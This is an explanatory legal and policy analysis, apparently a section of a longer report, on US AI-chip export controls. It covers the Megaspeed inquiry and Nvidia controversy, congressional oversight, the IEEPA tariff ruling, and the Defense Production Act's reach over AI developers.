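On November 9, 2026, the New York Times published a less flattering account, based mostly on unnamed officials and summarized in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel reportedly emailed BIS officials about the case, saying that Under Secretary Kessler had given Nvidia permission to get in touch. The staff declined a meeting and forwarded the emails. Hours later, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year, the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work, and Commerce did. The Times described this as a sudden halt to a monthslong investigation in its opening passage, which Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reproduces.

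Commerce answered that it had followed the rules and enforced them aggressively. The joint statement a week later complained of inaccurate reporting but didn't mention the August emails.

Even if every detail is right, the account doesn't establish that Nvidia got the inquiry stopped. Companies' lawyers often contact investigators, although not usually with an introduction from the official in charge of the agency. Prosecutors often ask a civil agency to hold off, because a second set of interviews can alert suspects and produce conflicting statements. Nvidia had also stopped selling to Megaspeed by then, which made the case somewhat less urgent.

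But a pause in the investigation has drawbacks, since Megaspeed could still try to buy servers containing Nvidia chips from other companies. Singapore reportedly asked the United States for help in September 2025 and later said it had received "limited information or assistance". Complicated smuggling cases can take years, so the lack of charges isn't suspicious in itself. A later administration could still bring a case within the five-year limitation period, unless a president had issued a pardon.

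Complaints about Commerce go beyond one set of emails. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported that investigators had turned to the FBI because, in one source's words, "cases died inside Commerce". Lutnick called the report "fake news", according to *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026).

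Two of Lutnick's colleagues have done him more damage by speaking on the record. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had agreed to put Megaspeed on a list of security risks, presumably the Entity List, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Lotz and Pantazi (2026), in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). Other departments can outvote Commerce on a listing, but Commerce writes and publishes the rule that puts it into effect. When reporters asked Trump about Lutnick on November 16, he said, "He might have delayed it." Neither man said why Lutnick would have wanted a delay.

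The Justice Department has treated Nvidia as a witness in its smuggling cases, not their focus, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). A department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

### The president and Nvidia's board

Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, after reports that he had had a relationship with Megaspeed's chief executive, whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Such a relationship could have given a foreign government a way to influence a man who was lobbying the president on export controls. Huang testified that she had never asked him to oppose the controls or to lobby Trump for sales to China.

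Accounts differ on when Trump learned of the suspicion. Unnamed sources told the Times that officials briefed him in October 2025, two months before he agreed to the H200 sales, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio raised the matter again during a trip to China in May 2026. Asked in November whether he had known at the time of the trip, Trump said, "No, I didn't hear about it then." If the October briefing took place, he approved a major concession to Nvidia while aware of a security concern about the person asking for it. The decision might still have been defensible, but he would have needed to explain it.

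On November 17, Nvidia's chairman told investors that the company didn't intend to bring Huang back. Trump spent the following days publicly urging the company to reinstate Huang. On November 23, eleven days after Huang resigned, the board voted unanimously to bring him back, and Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30 percent.

Huang testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that Trump had called him twice during his absence. He also said Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to the board to give assurances about Huang's return (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). Ro Khanna, now the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said Huang had told the House that Vance urged the board to reinstate him, according to Lotz (2026), in *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him*. Making officials available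 is milder than urging the board to reinstate Huang, but the two accounts may reflect different parts of one conversation.

Trump's own role is less in doubt. He said the board had asked him for an assurance on national security before it brought Huang back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia’s board before Jensen Huang’s return*). The White House called him "totally involved". Semafor, citing a single source, reported that he had dialed into a board meeting to argue for Huang (Mollman, *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*). Nvidia confirmed that input from "senior levels" of the government had convinced the board that Huang posed no security risk, but it did not identify the officials or their evidence.

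The administration's reason was economic. According to PBS News' *Why Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back on top* (2026), Trump has staked the country's growth on AI. He argues that the country has too few brilliant people to waste one. A president can reasonably care who runs the most important chip company in the world.

The president has no legal vote on Nvidia's chief executive, though no law forbids him to call its directors. But the directors would have found it hard to refuse Trump, because his officials decide on Nvidia's licenses, write the rules for its products and run an investigation in which the company is a witness. Trump also gave his assurance while that investigation was still open, so prosecutors would have to contradict their boss if they later found that Huang had done something wrong.

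Nvidia gave $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project. Huang said the White House had asked for support but that he didn't know who made the request, only that it wasn't Trump. A solicited gift from a company that needs export licenses looks bad, although nobody has produced evidence that Nvidia got anything in return.

### What Congress can demand

Senator Warren made her July 2026 demand about chip factories before the Megaspeed story broke. According to the Senate Banking Committee, the ECRA provision she used covers "any information obtained at any time" under the export regulations. It would probably cover any sales records that Nvidia gave Commerce about Megaspeed. It is less clear that it covers messages between officials, such as an instruction to pause the case, because Commerce didn't obtain those messages from anyone.

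ECRA sets no penalty for an official who ignores such a request, and a court might not enforce it. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit let a group of House members sue for records about Trump's Washington hotel under a different law that gives a minority of a committee a right to information. The members dropped the case in 2023 after the Supreme Court agreed to hear it, and the Court vacated the D.C. Circuit's decision. Warren could make the same argument, but she would have little precedent to support it.

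After the story broke, House committees sent letters asking for briefings. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, wrote to both Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Recipients don't have to answer such letters, although a chairman can usually follow one with a subpoena. Huang sat for more than eleven hours of closed questioning on December 1, and Nvidia's general counsel was questioned the next day.

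A witness who lies to Congress commits a crime, even if he testifies voluntarily. This matters here because a committee summary found that the two men's accounts appeared to conflict on several issues (Wang (2026), in *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress*). But Congress can only refer the matter to the Justice Department for prosecution, and Trump has already said that he saw nothing criminal in Huang's Senate testimony.

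Questioning also can't recover deleted messages. Huang said he routinely deletes messages and couldn't recall whether he had deleted any he exchanged with Trump or Lutnick. He generally took Trump's calls alone. A private citizen has no general duty to keep his texts, but deleting them to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. Congress might still find the government's side of the conversations in its files, since federal law requires the president and his officials to preserve records of official business.

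Senators of both parties were hostile at the public Senate hearing on December 3. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He also said it was hard to know the end users when its chips passed through other companies. Nvidia has since developed software to help locate its chips, but he conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it.

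Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, said Nvidia's general counsel had testified to having direct access to shape export rules before Commerce issued them, and to sharing draft directives with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. Agencies often consult the companies they regulate because officials need technical advice. Sharing drafts with Chinese buyers is much harder to justify, since it could give them time to stock up on chips.

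Bragg (2026), in *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony*, reports that Lutnick had agreed to testify and then backed out, which led a Republican senator to suggest a subpoena. After negotiations that involved the White House, Lutnick committed to a public hearing on December 17. The Banking Committee still authorized its chairman, Tim Scott, to subpoena him if he doesn't appear. Although Republicans control the committee, the authorization passed by voice vote without audible opposition.

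A subpoena would legally require Lutnick to appear, but enforcing it against a cabinet secretary is hard. The Senate could vote to refer him for contempt of Congress, a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. A federal prosecutor who answers to the president would then decide whether to charge him. In 2019 the House held another commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, in contempt over documents about the census, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute.

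A civil suit is not much more effective. The law that lets the Senate sue to enforce its subpoenas excludes federal officials who refuse on official grounds with the administration's approval. The House has sued officials without such a law, but when it tried to question Trump's former White House counsel in 2019, it did not get the interview until 2021, after Trump had left office. Each house can also detain a witness itself, but neither has done so since the 1930s. A private witness such as Huang has weaker grounds for refusing than a federal official and is more likely to face charges.

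Khanna has called for Lutnick's impeachment, which would require a majority of the House. Removing him would then require two-thirds of the Senate. The threat of a subpoena has already helped get him to commit to a date. Senators can also hold up the department's nominations and funding, and Lutnick has more to fear from an angry Republican majority than from a contempt citation.

### The rule of November 16

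BIS published a 132-page interim final rule on AI chips on November 16, 2026, during the uproar. The rule is meant to stop companies headquartered in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, from training advanced models on American chips in other people's data centers. Exporters, chip factories and data centers must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Lutnick had determined that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. If such a requirement had been in force a few years earlier, BIS could have examined Megaspeed's purchases before the chips reached Singapore. The rule restores a small part of the worldwide license requirement that the administration stopped enforcing in May 2025.

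Some of the timing looks political. BIS issued the rule a week after the Times report and four days after Huang resigned, and Commerce defended its handling of Megaspeed the next day. The administration had spent a year and a half promising to replace the Diffusion Rule without doing so. Johnson said the department was rushing.

The form of the rule is weaker evidence. BIS skipped the usual comment period, but it had done the same with its first chip rule in 2022, when there was no scandal to distract from. It also gave companies with pending or ongoing sales 90 days to get licenses, which is a long time for an emergency measure. Officials can't easily write 132 pages of technical regulation in a week, so most likely they had a draft ready and someone decided to release it because of the scandal. The White House said that its policy of keeping the best chips from Chinese shell companies had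 not changed.

Political pressure can produce a good rule, and members of both parties had been asking for tighter controls for months. An exporter that loses a sale to Brazil may disagree, but it can't sue under the APA, so proof that BIS acted to protect Lutnick wouldn't help it much in court.

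## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act after the Supreme Court's tariff ruling

Besides the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), a president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to stop a chip sale. IEEPA also covers transactions that aren't exports, such as investments, imports and cloud computing contracts. The U.S. Supreme Court ended Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026 but left in place the president's power under IEEPA to forbid transactions, so a president can probably still use the law to ban AI chip sales, though not to tax the chips.

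### From a threat to an order

To use IEEPA, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The president then issues an order, usually directing a cabinet secretary to write the detailed rules. The order may only "deal with" the declared threat. A different threat needs a new declaration, which the president can sign quickly.

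Section 1702 uses nine verbs to list what the order may do: investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent and prohibit. They apply to eleven kinds of dealing in foreign-linked property, including acquisition, use, transfer, importation and exportation. In the tariff case, Justice Elena Kagan multiplied the verbs by the dealings and counted 99 possible actions. For example, a president could "prohibit" the "exportation" of chips to a Chinese company or "investigate" an American firm's "transfer" of servers to a foreign one.

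### When the emergency law replaced the export law

The United States controlled exports of civilian technology under IEEPA for most of the period from 1994 to 2018, because Congress had let the dedicated export control law expire.

That law was the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress renewed it for only short periods, which gave it frequent opportunities to reconsider its policy, according to *The Department of Defense's Role in Free-World Export Licensing*, a 1988 note in the Duke Law Journal. The frequent deadlines also made a lapse more likely, and the act lapsed in 1983. The House and Senate then disagreed over whether the Defense Department should be able to veto high-technology exports to friendly countries. President Reagan declared an emergency and kept the export regulations in force under IEEPA. He also ordered the Pentagon to review such exports himself, and Congress renewed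 the act in 1985 without addressing those reviews.

The act expired again in 1990, 1994 and August 2001, and Congress did not revive it after that. President George W. Bush's 2001 order described the emergency as foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology, in light of the act's expiration. The "unusual and extraordinary threat" was therefore partly a result of Congress's own inaction. Bush's successors renewed the emergency every year until Congress passed ECRA in 2018, 17 years after the order.

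Courts accepted the practice. President Ford had done the same thing in 1976 under an older emergency law, the Trading with the Enemy Act, and prosecutors later charged a California company that had shipped laser mirrors to the Soviet Union during the gap. The company argued that the regulations had expired with the statute. In *United States v. Spawr Optical Research* (1982), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions. The judges would not review the emergency declaration itself, but they were willing to check whether the president's measures fell within the emergency law.

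An expiry date on an export law is therefore a weaker check on the president than it seems. If ECRA were no longer in force, a president could probably keep the chip controls in place with a single order. But in these cases Congress had only failed to act, and there was little sign that it wanted the controls to end. If Congress passed a law forbidding a particular restriction and a president imposed it under IEEPA anyway, the case would look much more like the steel seizure.

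### Emergency orders on AI and related technology

Presidents have used IEEPA for several technology programs that ECRA doesn't fit well.

In August 2023 President Biden declared an emergency over China's development of sensitive technologies. He told the Treasury to restrict American investment in them, out of concern that investors bring expertise and contacts as well as money. Under rules that took effect in January 2025, an American generally can't invest in a Chinese company that is developing an AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and must notify the Treasury about investments in companies developing some smaller models.

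Congress has since made this program permanent. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which passed in December 2025, extended it to more technologies and to countries such as Russia and Iran (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). Congress placed the new provisions in the Defense Production Act, and the Treasury has proposed a rule to carry them out (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*). The Treasury is taking comments on the rule until December 7, 2026.

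The Treasury's proposal would ban American investments above $50,000 in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). It would exempt many financial investments, including stock purchases.

Under the new statute, the program no longer depends on a president renewing an emergency each year. The Treasury can add technologies to the five sectors Congress named, as it has proposed to do with biotechnology, but it must first consult congressional committees and take public comments, as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026) explains. In *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, the research firm Rhodium Group read the broad proposal as a sign that competition with China will put hard limits on Trump's dealmaking.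 This may be premature, since the administration suspended the Affiliates Rule in a bargain over rare earth metals and could similarly soften this proposal before making it final. Dropping the program entirely would be harder because the law directs the Treasury to issue regulations.

In another order, from May 2019, Trump declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' role in the supply chain for information and communications technology. The order lets the secretary of commerce ban transactions in such technology if a company controlled by a foreign adversary designed or made it. The Commerce Department used it in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus software, and in January 2025 to issue a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. Both Trump and Biden renewed the emergency. The order mainly concerns what Americans buy, so a president could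 use it to keep Chinese AI chips out of American data centers, but not to stop Nvidia from selling chips to China.

The plan to make cloud providers check their customers has had less success. In January 2021 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. In October 2023 Biden added a requirement to report foreigners training large AI models. IEEPA was the natural basis for these requirements, because BIS didn't generally treat renting out a chip's computing power as exporting the chip. BIS proposed a rule in January 2024 but hadn't finished it when Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back but left his own in place.

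The November 2026 BIS rule on the remote use of AI chips now covers some of the same matters. Wang (2026) notes in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that the rule also gives the secretary of commerce wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

### The tariff ruling

Early in 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs. The drug trafficking tariffs were 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods, and the trade deficit tariffs were at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The rates changed often, and the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. Seven small businesses and twelve states sued in two cases.

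On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which Chief Justice John Roberts noted are separated by sixteen other words in the statute.

Roberts gave several reasons why "regulate" doesn't include taxing. Many federal laws give officials power to regulate something, but the government couldn't name one in which that power included taxing. The Securities and Exchange Commission can regulate the trading of securities, for example, but nobody thinks it can tax trades. When Congress does delegate tariff powers, it uses words like "duty" and usually limits the rate, duration or procedure. The other verbs in section 1702 let a president control foreign transactions, but none authorizes raising revenue. IEEPA covers exports as well as imports, so if "regulate" included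 taxing, the act would also authorize export taxes, which the Constitution forbids.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine to reject the tariffs. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied partly on the doctrine, which requires the executive to show clear authorization from Congress before it uses a broadly worded law to claim a power of great economic and political significance. The Court had used it in 2023 to stop Biden from canceling $430 billion of student debt. Roberts thought it applied with particular force to taxation, with no exception for emergencies. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough to defeat the tariffs, and declined to join that part of the opinion.

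Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He pointed out that everyone agreed IEEPA allows quotas and embargoes. On the majority's reading, a president could block all imports from China but couldn't charge a $1 tariff on them. Some history also supported his view. President Nixon imposed a 10 percent tariff on most imports in 1971, and an appeals court upheld it under the same words in the Trading with the Enemy Act. Two years after that ruling, Congress copied the words into IEEPA. Roberts replied that one decision by a specialized appeals court hadn't settled what the words meant.

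Kavanaugh's comparison of tariffs with embargoes is awkward for the majority, since a small tariff does far less damage than a total ban. But a ban is also harder to abuse. It angers the companies that lose business and, unlike a tariff, brings the government no money while it lasts, so a president has a reason to lift it.

### Banning what a president may not tax

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to say exactly how far the power to regulate importation goes, but no justice doubted that IEEPA allows bans. Kagan wrote that quotas and quarantines fit well with the other powers IEEPA lists. The statute's text includes both "prohibit" and "exportation."

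Trump used the remaining power six months later, in The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). The order restricts the purchase, import and installation of certain foreign-made equipment for the electrical grid, probably to target Chinese hardware (Hess, *Trump declares emergency over foreign grid equipment, likely eyeing Chinese power hardware*, 2026). It lets the secretary of energy prohibit transactions with foreign entities that pose a security risk (Willrich, *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*, 2026). A president could write much the same order about AI chips, with the secretary of commerce in place of the secretary of energy.

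The major questions doctrine would do little to help someone challenging such an order. Only three justices applied it in the tariff case, and the three dissenters think it does not apply to foreign affairs. Even the justices who favor it consider whether a president has suddenly claimed a new power under an old law, and presidents have banned exports under IEEPA for decades.

The law is less clear on what a president may ask for in exchange for lifting a ban. IEEPA lets presidents act through licenses, so a president could ban all chip sales to China and then license those that come with a payment. After the tariff ruling, a court would probably strike down a demand under IEEPA for 15 percent of the revenue, because IEEPA doesn't allow the president to raise money. The ruling doesn't cover other demands, such as a promise to build a factory in Ohio.

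The best precedent for using a ban as leverage is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). After Iranians took American diplomats hostage in 1979, President Carter froze Iranian assets in the United States under IEEPA. In January 1981 he agreed to return assets and move American companies' claims against Iran to an international tribunal, and Iran released the hostages. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that said Iran owed it more than $3 million, sued because the deal canceled its hold on Iranian property. The Supreme Court ruled for the government and described frozen assets as a "bargaining chip" for the president.

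But Carter was bargaining to end the emergency he had declared. A president who banned chip sales over a military threat, then lifted the ban in return for soybean purchases, would not be dealing with that threat. In May 2025 the trade court that first heard one of the tariff cases rejected the drug tariffs partly for this reason. It held that pressuring a country to act on drugs wasn't the same as dealing with the drugs. The Supreme Court decided the case on other grounds, so the question remains open. This may be the most promising argument for a company that suspects a president of using national security to win something unrelated.

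### Foreign property and information

IEEPA covers only property in which a foreigner has an interest. A president can't use it to stop an American AI company from selling a model to an American hospital if no foreigner has an interest in the sale. But courts have interpreted "interest" broadly. In 2002 an appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of an Illinois charity because the money was meant to benefit people abroad. A president might try a similar argument against a frontier AI company with large foreign shareholders. That argument would be hard to make, since the president would also have to show that the order dealt with a foreign threat, but the statute's text doesn't plainly rule it out.

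The word "property" also limits the president's power under the Act. The appeals court that ruled for the users of Tornado Cash in 2024 found that the software in question wasn't property because nobody could own or control it. A Chinese company's AI model differs, even if anyone can download it, because the company normally keeps the copyright and publishes the model under a license.

Congress also exempted "informational materials" such as publications, films and news feeds, and barred presidents from regulating them even "indirectly". Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020 failed because of this exemption. He issued an order under IEEPA that August, citing the danger that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data through the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance. The Commerce Department then prohibited app stores from offering TikTok and other companies from hosting it.

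The government argued that it was regulating business services, not videos. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), a judge in Washington found that the ban would still stop Americans from sharing information, and blocked the app store restrictions hours before they were due to take effect. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), three people who made a living from their TikTok videos persuaded a judge in Philadelphia to block the hosting restrictions. Neither judge denied that the security concern was serious. Biden withdrew the order in 2021. In 2024, Congress passed a separate law requiring that TikTok be sold or banned, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

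The exemption for informational materials wouldn't help Nvidia, because a processor isn't informational material. It might help someone who distributes a Chinese AI model in the United States. The model's weights are numbers in a published file, which makes them look like information, but they also work like a machine, and courts haven't settled which comparison is better. The exemption also doesn't cover material subject to certain national security export controls, so it would protect a closed American model less well.

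ECRA also gives a president more protection from judges than IEEPA does, because Congress excluded ECRA from the APA but didn't exclude IEEPA. When an agency carries out an IEEPA order, a company with standing can usually argue that the agency acted arbitrarily. The Washington judge accepted that argument from TikTok in December 2020. If the Commerce Department had stopped H20 exports under IEEPA, Nvidia could have asked a court whether the supercomputer risk was real.

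### Ending an emergency

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was supposed to stop emergencies from going on forever. A declaration expires after a year unless the president renews it, and each house of Congress must consider every six months whether to end it. Presidents renew declarations routinely, and Congress has mostly ignored the six-month reviews. As Roberts noted in the tariff case, dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, including the one Carter declared over the hostages in Iran.

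Originally, a majority of each house of Congress could end an emergency without the president's agreement. After the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) made that procedure unconstitutional, Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president can now keep an emergency in force with the support of only a third of one house.

Congress has rarely ended an emergency since then. In 2019 it voted twice to end the one Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and the first attempt to override him got 248 votes to 181 in the House, well short of two-thirds. In 2025 the Senate voted to end the emergencies behind the tariffs on Canada and Brazil, but House leaders used procedural rules to put off votes there. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023 with a resolution that Biden signed, a month before he planned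 to end the emergency himself.

These votes showed that some of the president's own party objected, and a resolution to end an emergency gets a faster procedure in the Senate than an ordinary bill. But if a president banned chip sales under IEEPA for a bad reason, Congress would probably not lift the ban in time to help anyone.

### How closely judges should look

After *Dames & Moore*, judges got used to deferring to presidents on economic emergencies. Lower courts tended to give the 1981 result more weight than the Supreme Court's warnings that its decision was narrow. The Court had even found that IEEPA didn't authorize one part of Carter's deal, the suspension of claims, and upheld that part because Congress had long tolerated similar settlements. Roberts repeated the warnings in 2026 when the government cited the case to defend its tariffs.

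Evans (2026), in *Trade, Tariffs, Sanctions and Security*, argues that this deference made sense when presidents rarely cited national security to restrict trade, but that they now do so routinely. Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, says judges should consider a restriction's purpose. If it keeps a rival from gaining a strategic advantage, they should defer, because the president may have secret information and is acting as commander in chief. One example is the American government's 1990 order that a Chinese-controlled company sell an aircraft parts maker, over fears that the Chinese military would get jet engine technology. If a restriction protects a weak domestic industry, judges should be much more skeptical, because the relevant facts are usually public and national security is more likely to be a pretext for economic policy. Evans puts Biden's attempt to block the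 sale of U.S. Steel to a Japanese company in this group.

The distinction works quite well for chips. The letter that stopped H20 exports was about Chinese supercomputers, so a judge following Evans would defer. The stated reason for the H200 tariff was American dependence on foreign factories, which a judge can examine with ordinary economic evidence. Many measures have both purposes, which is why Evans proposes a sliding scale instead of a strict division. The larger problem is that officials write the justification, so if judges reviewed industrial policy more strictly, government lawyers would learn to describe every measure as a way to hold back China.

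Kavanaugh argued for deference in his dissent. He said Congress often gives presidents broad discretion in foreign affairs on purpose, because it can't predict what they will face, and that judges who demand more precise language are overriding that choice. Deference on chip bans also has a practical justification. If a judge wrongly blocks an export ban, Nvidia could ship thousands of chips before an appeals court corrects the mistake, and nobody could get them back. A mistake about a tariff is easier to undo, since the government can collect or refund the money later. This practical argument fits Evans's distinction better than Kavanaugh's broader rule.

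The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* argues that the tariff ruling disrupts the whole habit of treating trade as the president's natural domain. That is probably too hopeful about chip bans. Roberts emphasized that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone, and he expressly set aside "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". A judge who wants to defer to a president on exports to the Chinese military can still cite most of the old cases, and the tariff ruling gives little reason not to.

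## The Defense Production Act as a way to compel AI companies

IEEPA gives a president little power over an American AI developer with American customers, because it covers only property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Defense Production Act (DPA) has no such limit. It lets the government require companies to fill its orders before anyone else's, and in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use it to obtain the company's models without restrictions on their use. It is unclear whether the act authorizes this. Most of the act will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it again.

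### Orders, money and information

Title I of the act lets the president require a company to accept a defense contract it is capable of performing, and to put that contract ahead of its other work. The president can also allocate goods, services and facilities among users, on whatever terms he thinks national defense requires. The government used allocation to divide up the supply of copper and aluminum during the Korean War.

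The president must make two extra findings before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and defense needs must be impossible to meet otherwise without disrupting civilian supply badly enough to cause hardship. The statute requires these findings only for controls on general distribution, although the Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition for any use of Title I. Under the statute, the president would need them to ration all AI chips, but not to make one company supply its model to the Pentagon before other customers.

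Officials have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War. One exception came in April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) banned the export of certain masks and gloves without its approval. A president could try to restrict AI chip exports the same way during a shortage, without using any export control law.

Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest recipient was a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. Trump had formally determined in April that gas transmission and processing were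 essential to national defense. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have stretched the idea of national defense to subsidize industries they favor.

Some Title III spending above $50 million requires an act of Congress, but a president can waive the requirement in a national emergency or to prevent a serious shortage, and both Biden and Trump have done so. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funds for fiscal 2027, more than twice what Congress had appropriated since 2020. In July 2025 the Pentagon used Title III to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company, although the act doesn't explicitly mention buying shares.

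Title VII defines "national defense" to include energy production, homeland security, space and critical infrastructure protection as well as the military. It also lets the president demand information from companies. A separate provision gives competitors some protection from antitrust suits when they coordinate under a government-approved agreement. Trump used that provision's wording in a June 2026 memorandum about munitions and supply chains, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

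### From a rated order to delivery

Besides licensing exports, BIS runs the priorities system for most industrial goods. The Pentagon has placed roughly 300,000 rated orders a year under BIS's rules in recent years. Most are for military equipment and parts, and hardly anyone outside the industry notices them.

A rated order looks much like an ordinary purchase order. It must include a priority rating, a specific delivery date, a signature and a statement that it is certified for national defense. Orders rated "DX", which are for the most urgent programs, take precedence over orders rated "DO", which take precedence over unrated orders. A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and it must explain any rejection in writing.

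The company must reject an order it can't fill by the requested date, and say when it could fill it. It may reject an order if the buyer won't meet the company's regularly established terms of sale, if it doesn't supply that item or service, or if it makes the item only for its own use. The Commerce Department can override these optional grounds for refusal.

After accepting a rated order, the company rearranges its schedule and passes the rating on to its own suppliers. Suppose an AI developer can handle 100 million requests an hour and its customers make 90 million. If the Pentagon places a rated order for 30 million, the developer has 70 million left for everyone else and must turn away 20 million. The government pays for the order, and the company can't charge it more than it charges comparable customers or impose different terms.

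A company that considers an order unreasonable can ask BIS for an exception, but it generally has to comply while it waits. Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier AI company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

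Customers the developer turned away might sue. The DPA protects the developer from damages for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. It doesn't make the government cover the developer's other losses. The makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the government had ordered for the Vietnam War, settled with veterans and then sought reimbursement from the government. In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected their claim, reasoning that the DPA gives companies immunity from liability but doesn't entitle them to indemnity.

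A company can challenge a DPA order in court more easily than an ECRA decision. Congress exempted DPA regulations from the APA's chapter on rulemaking and hearings, and instead required a comment period of at least 30 days, which officials can postpone in urgent cases. But it left the APA's chapter on judicial review in place, so a developer could argue that BIS or the Pentagon had acted arbitrarily or exceeded its authority. However, the statute lets the president act when he "deems" something necessary, which gives a judge few standards for reviewing the decision.

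### Ventilators and late airliners

The ventilator orders of 2020 were close to the act's ordinary use, though far more public. On March 27, as hospitals feared running out of ventilators, Trump directed the secretary of health and human services to make General Motors accept and prioritize ventilator contracts. The company was already preparing to build them with Ventec, a small manufacturer that had a working design. In April the department signed a $489 million rated contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators by the end of August. A separate presidential order helped six established ventilator manufacturers get parts.

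These orders were about speed and priority during a shortage. The General Motors case is a weak precedent for compelling a company to make a new product because General Motors, which had never sold a ventilator, had volunteered. The wider pandemic effort was less orderly, and according to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA acknowledged that it may not have had enough trained staff to manage its use of the act.

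Officials often get priority without issuing an order. During the Vietnam War, the military needed many of the same parts and engines as the airlines, and it usually asked manufacturers to put its needs first instead of formally directing them. McDonnell Douglas was late delivering many of the nearly 100 jets Eastern Air Lines had ordered, and a jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million.

In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court threw out the damages award and sent the case back. The contracts excused delays caused by government priorities, and the court held that informal requests could count, because a manufacturer shouldn't have to refuse to cooperate until it receives a formal order that everyone knows the government could issue. This is fair to the manufacturer, which would otherwise have to choose between its customer and the army. But it also makes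 it easier for a company to give in to pressure from officials who have signed nothing a court could review.

### The reporting duty for large models

President Biden was the first to use the DPA on AI developers. His executive order of October 30, 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training or planning to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

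A rough calculation shows how much training this meant. If a company runs 30,000 H100s and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, then:

*time = 10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days*

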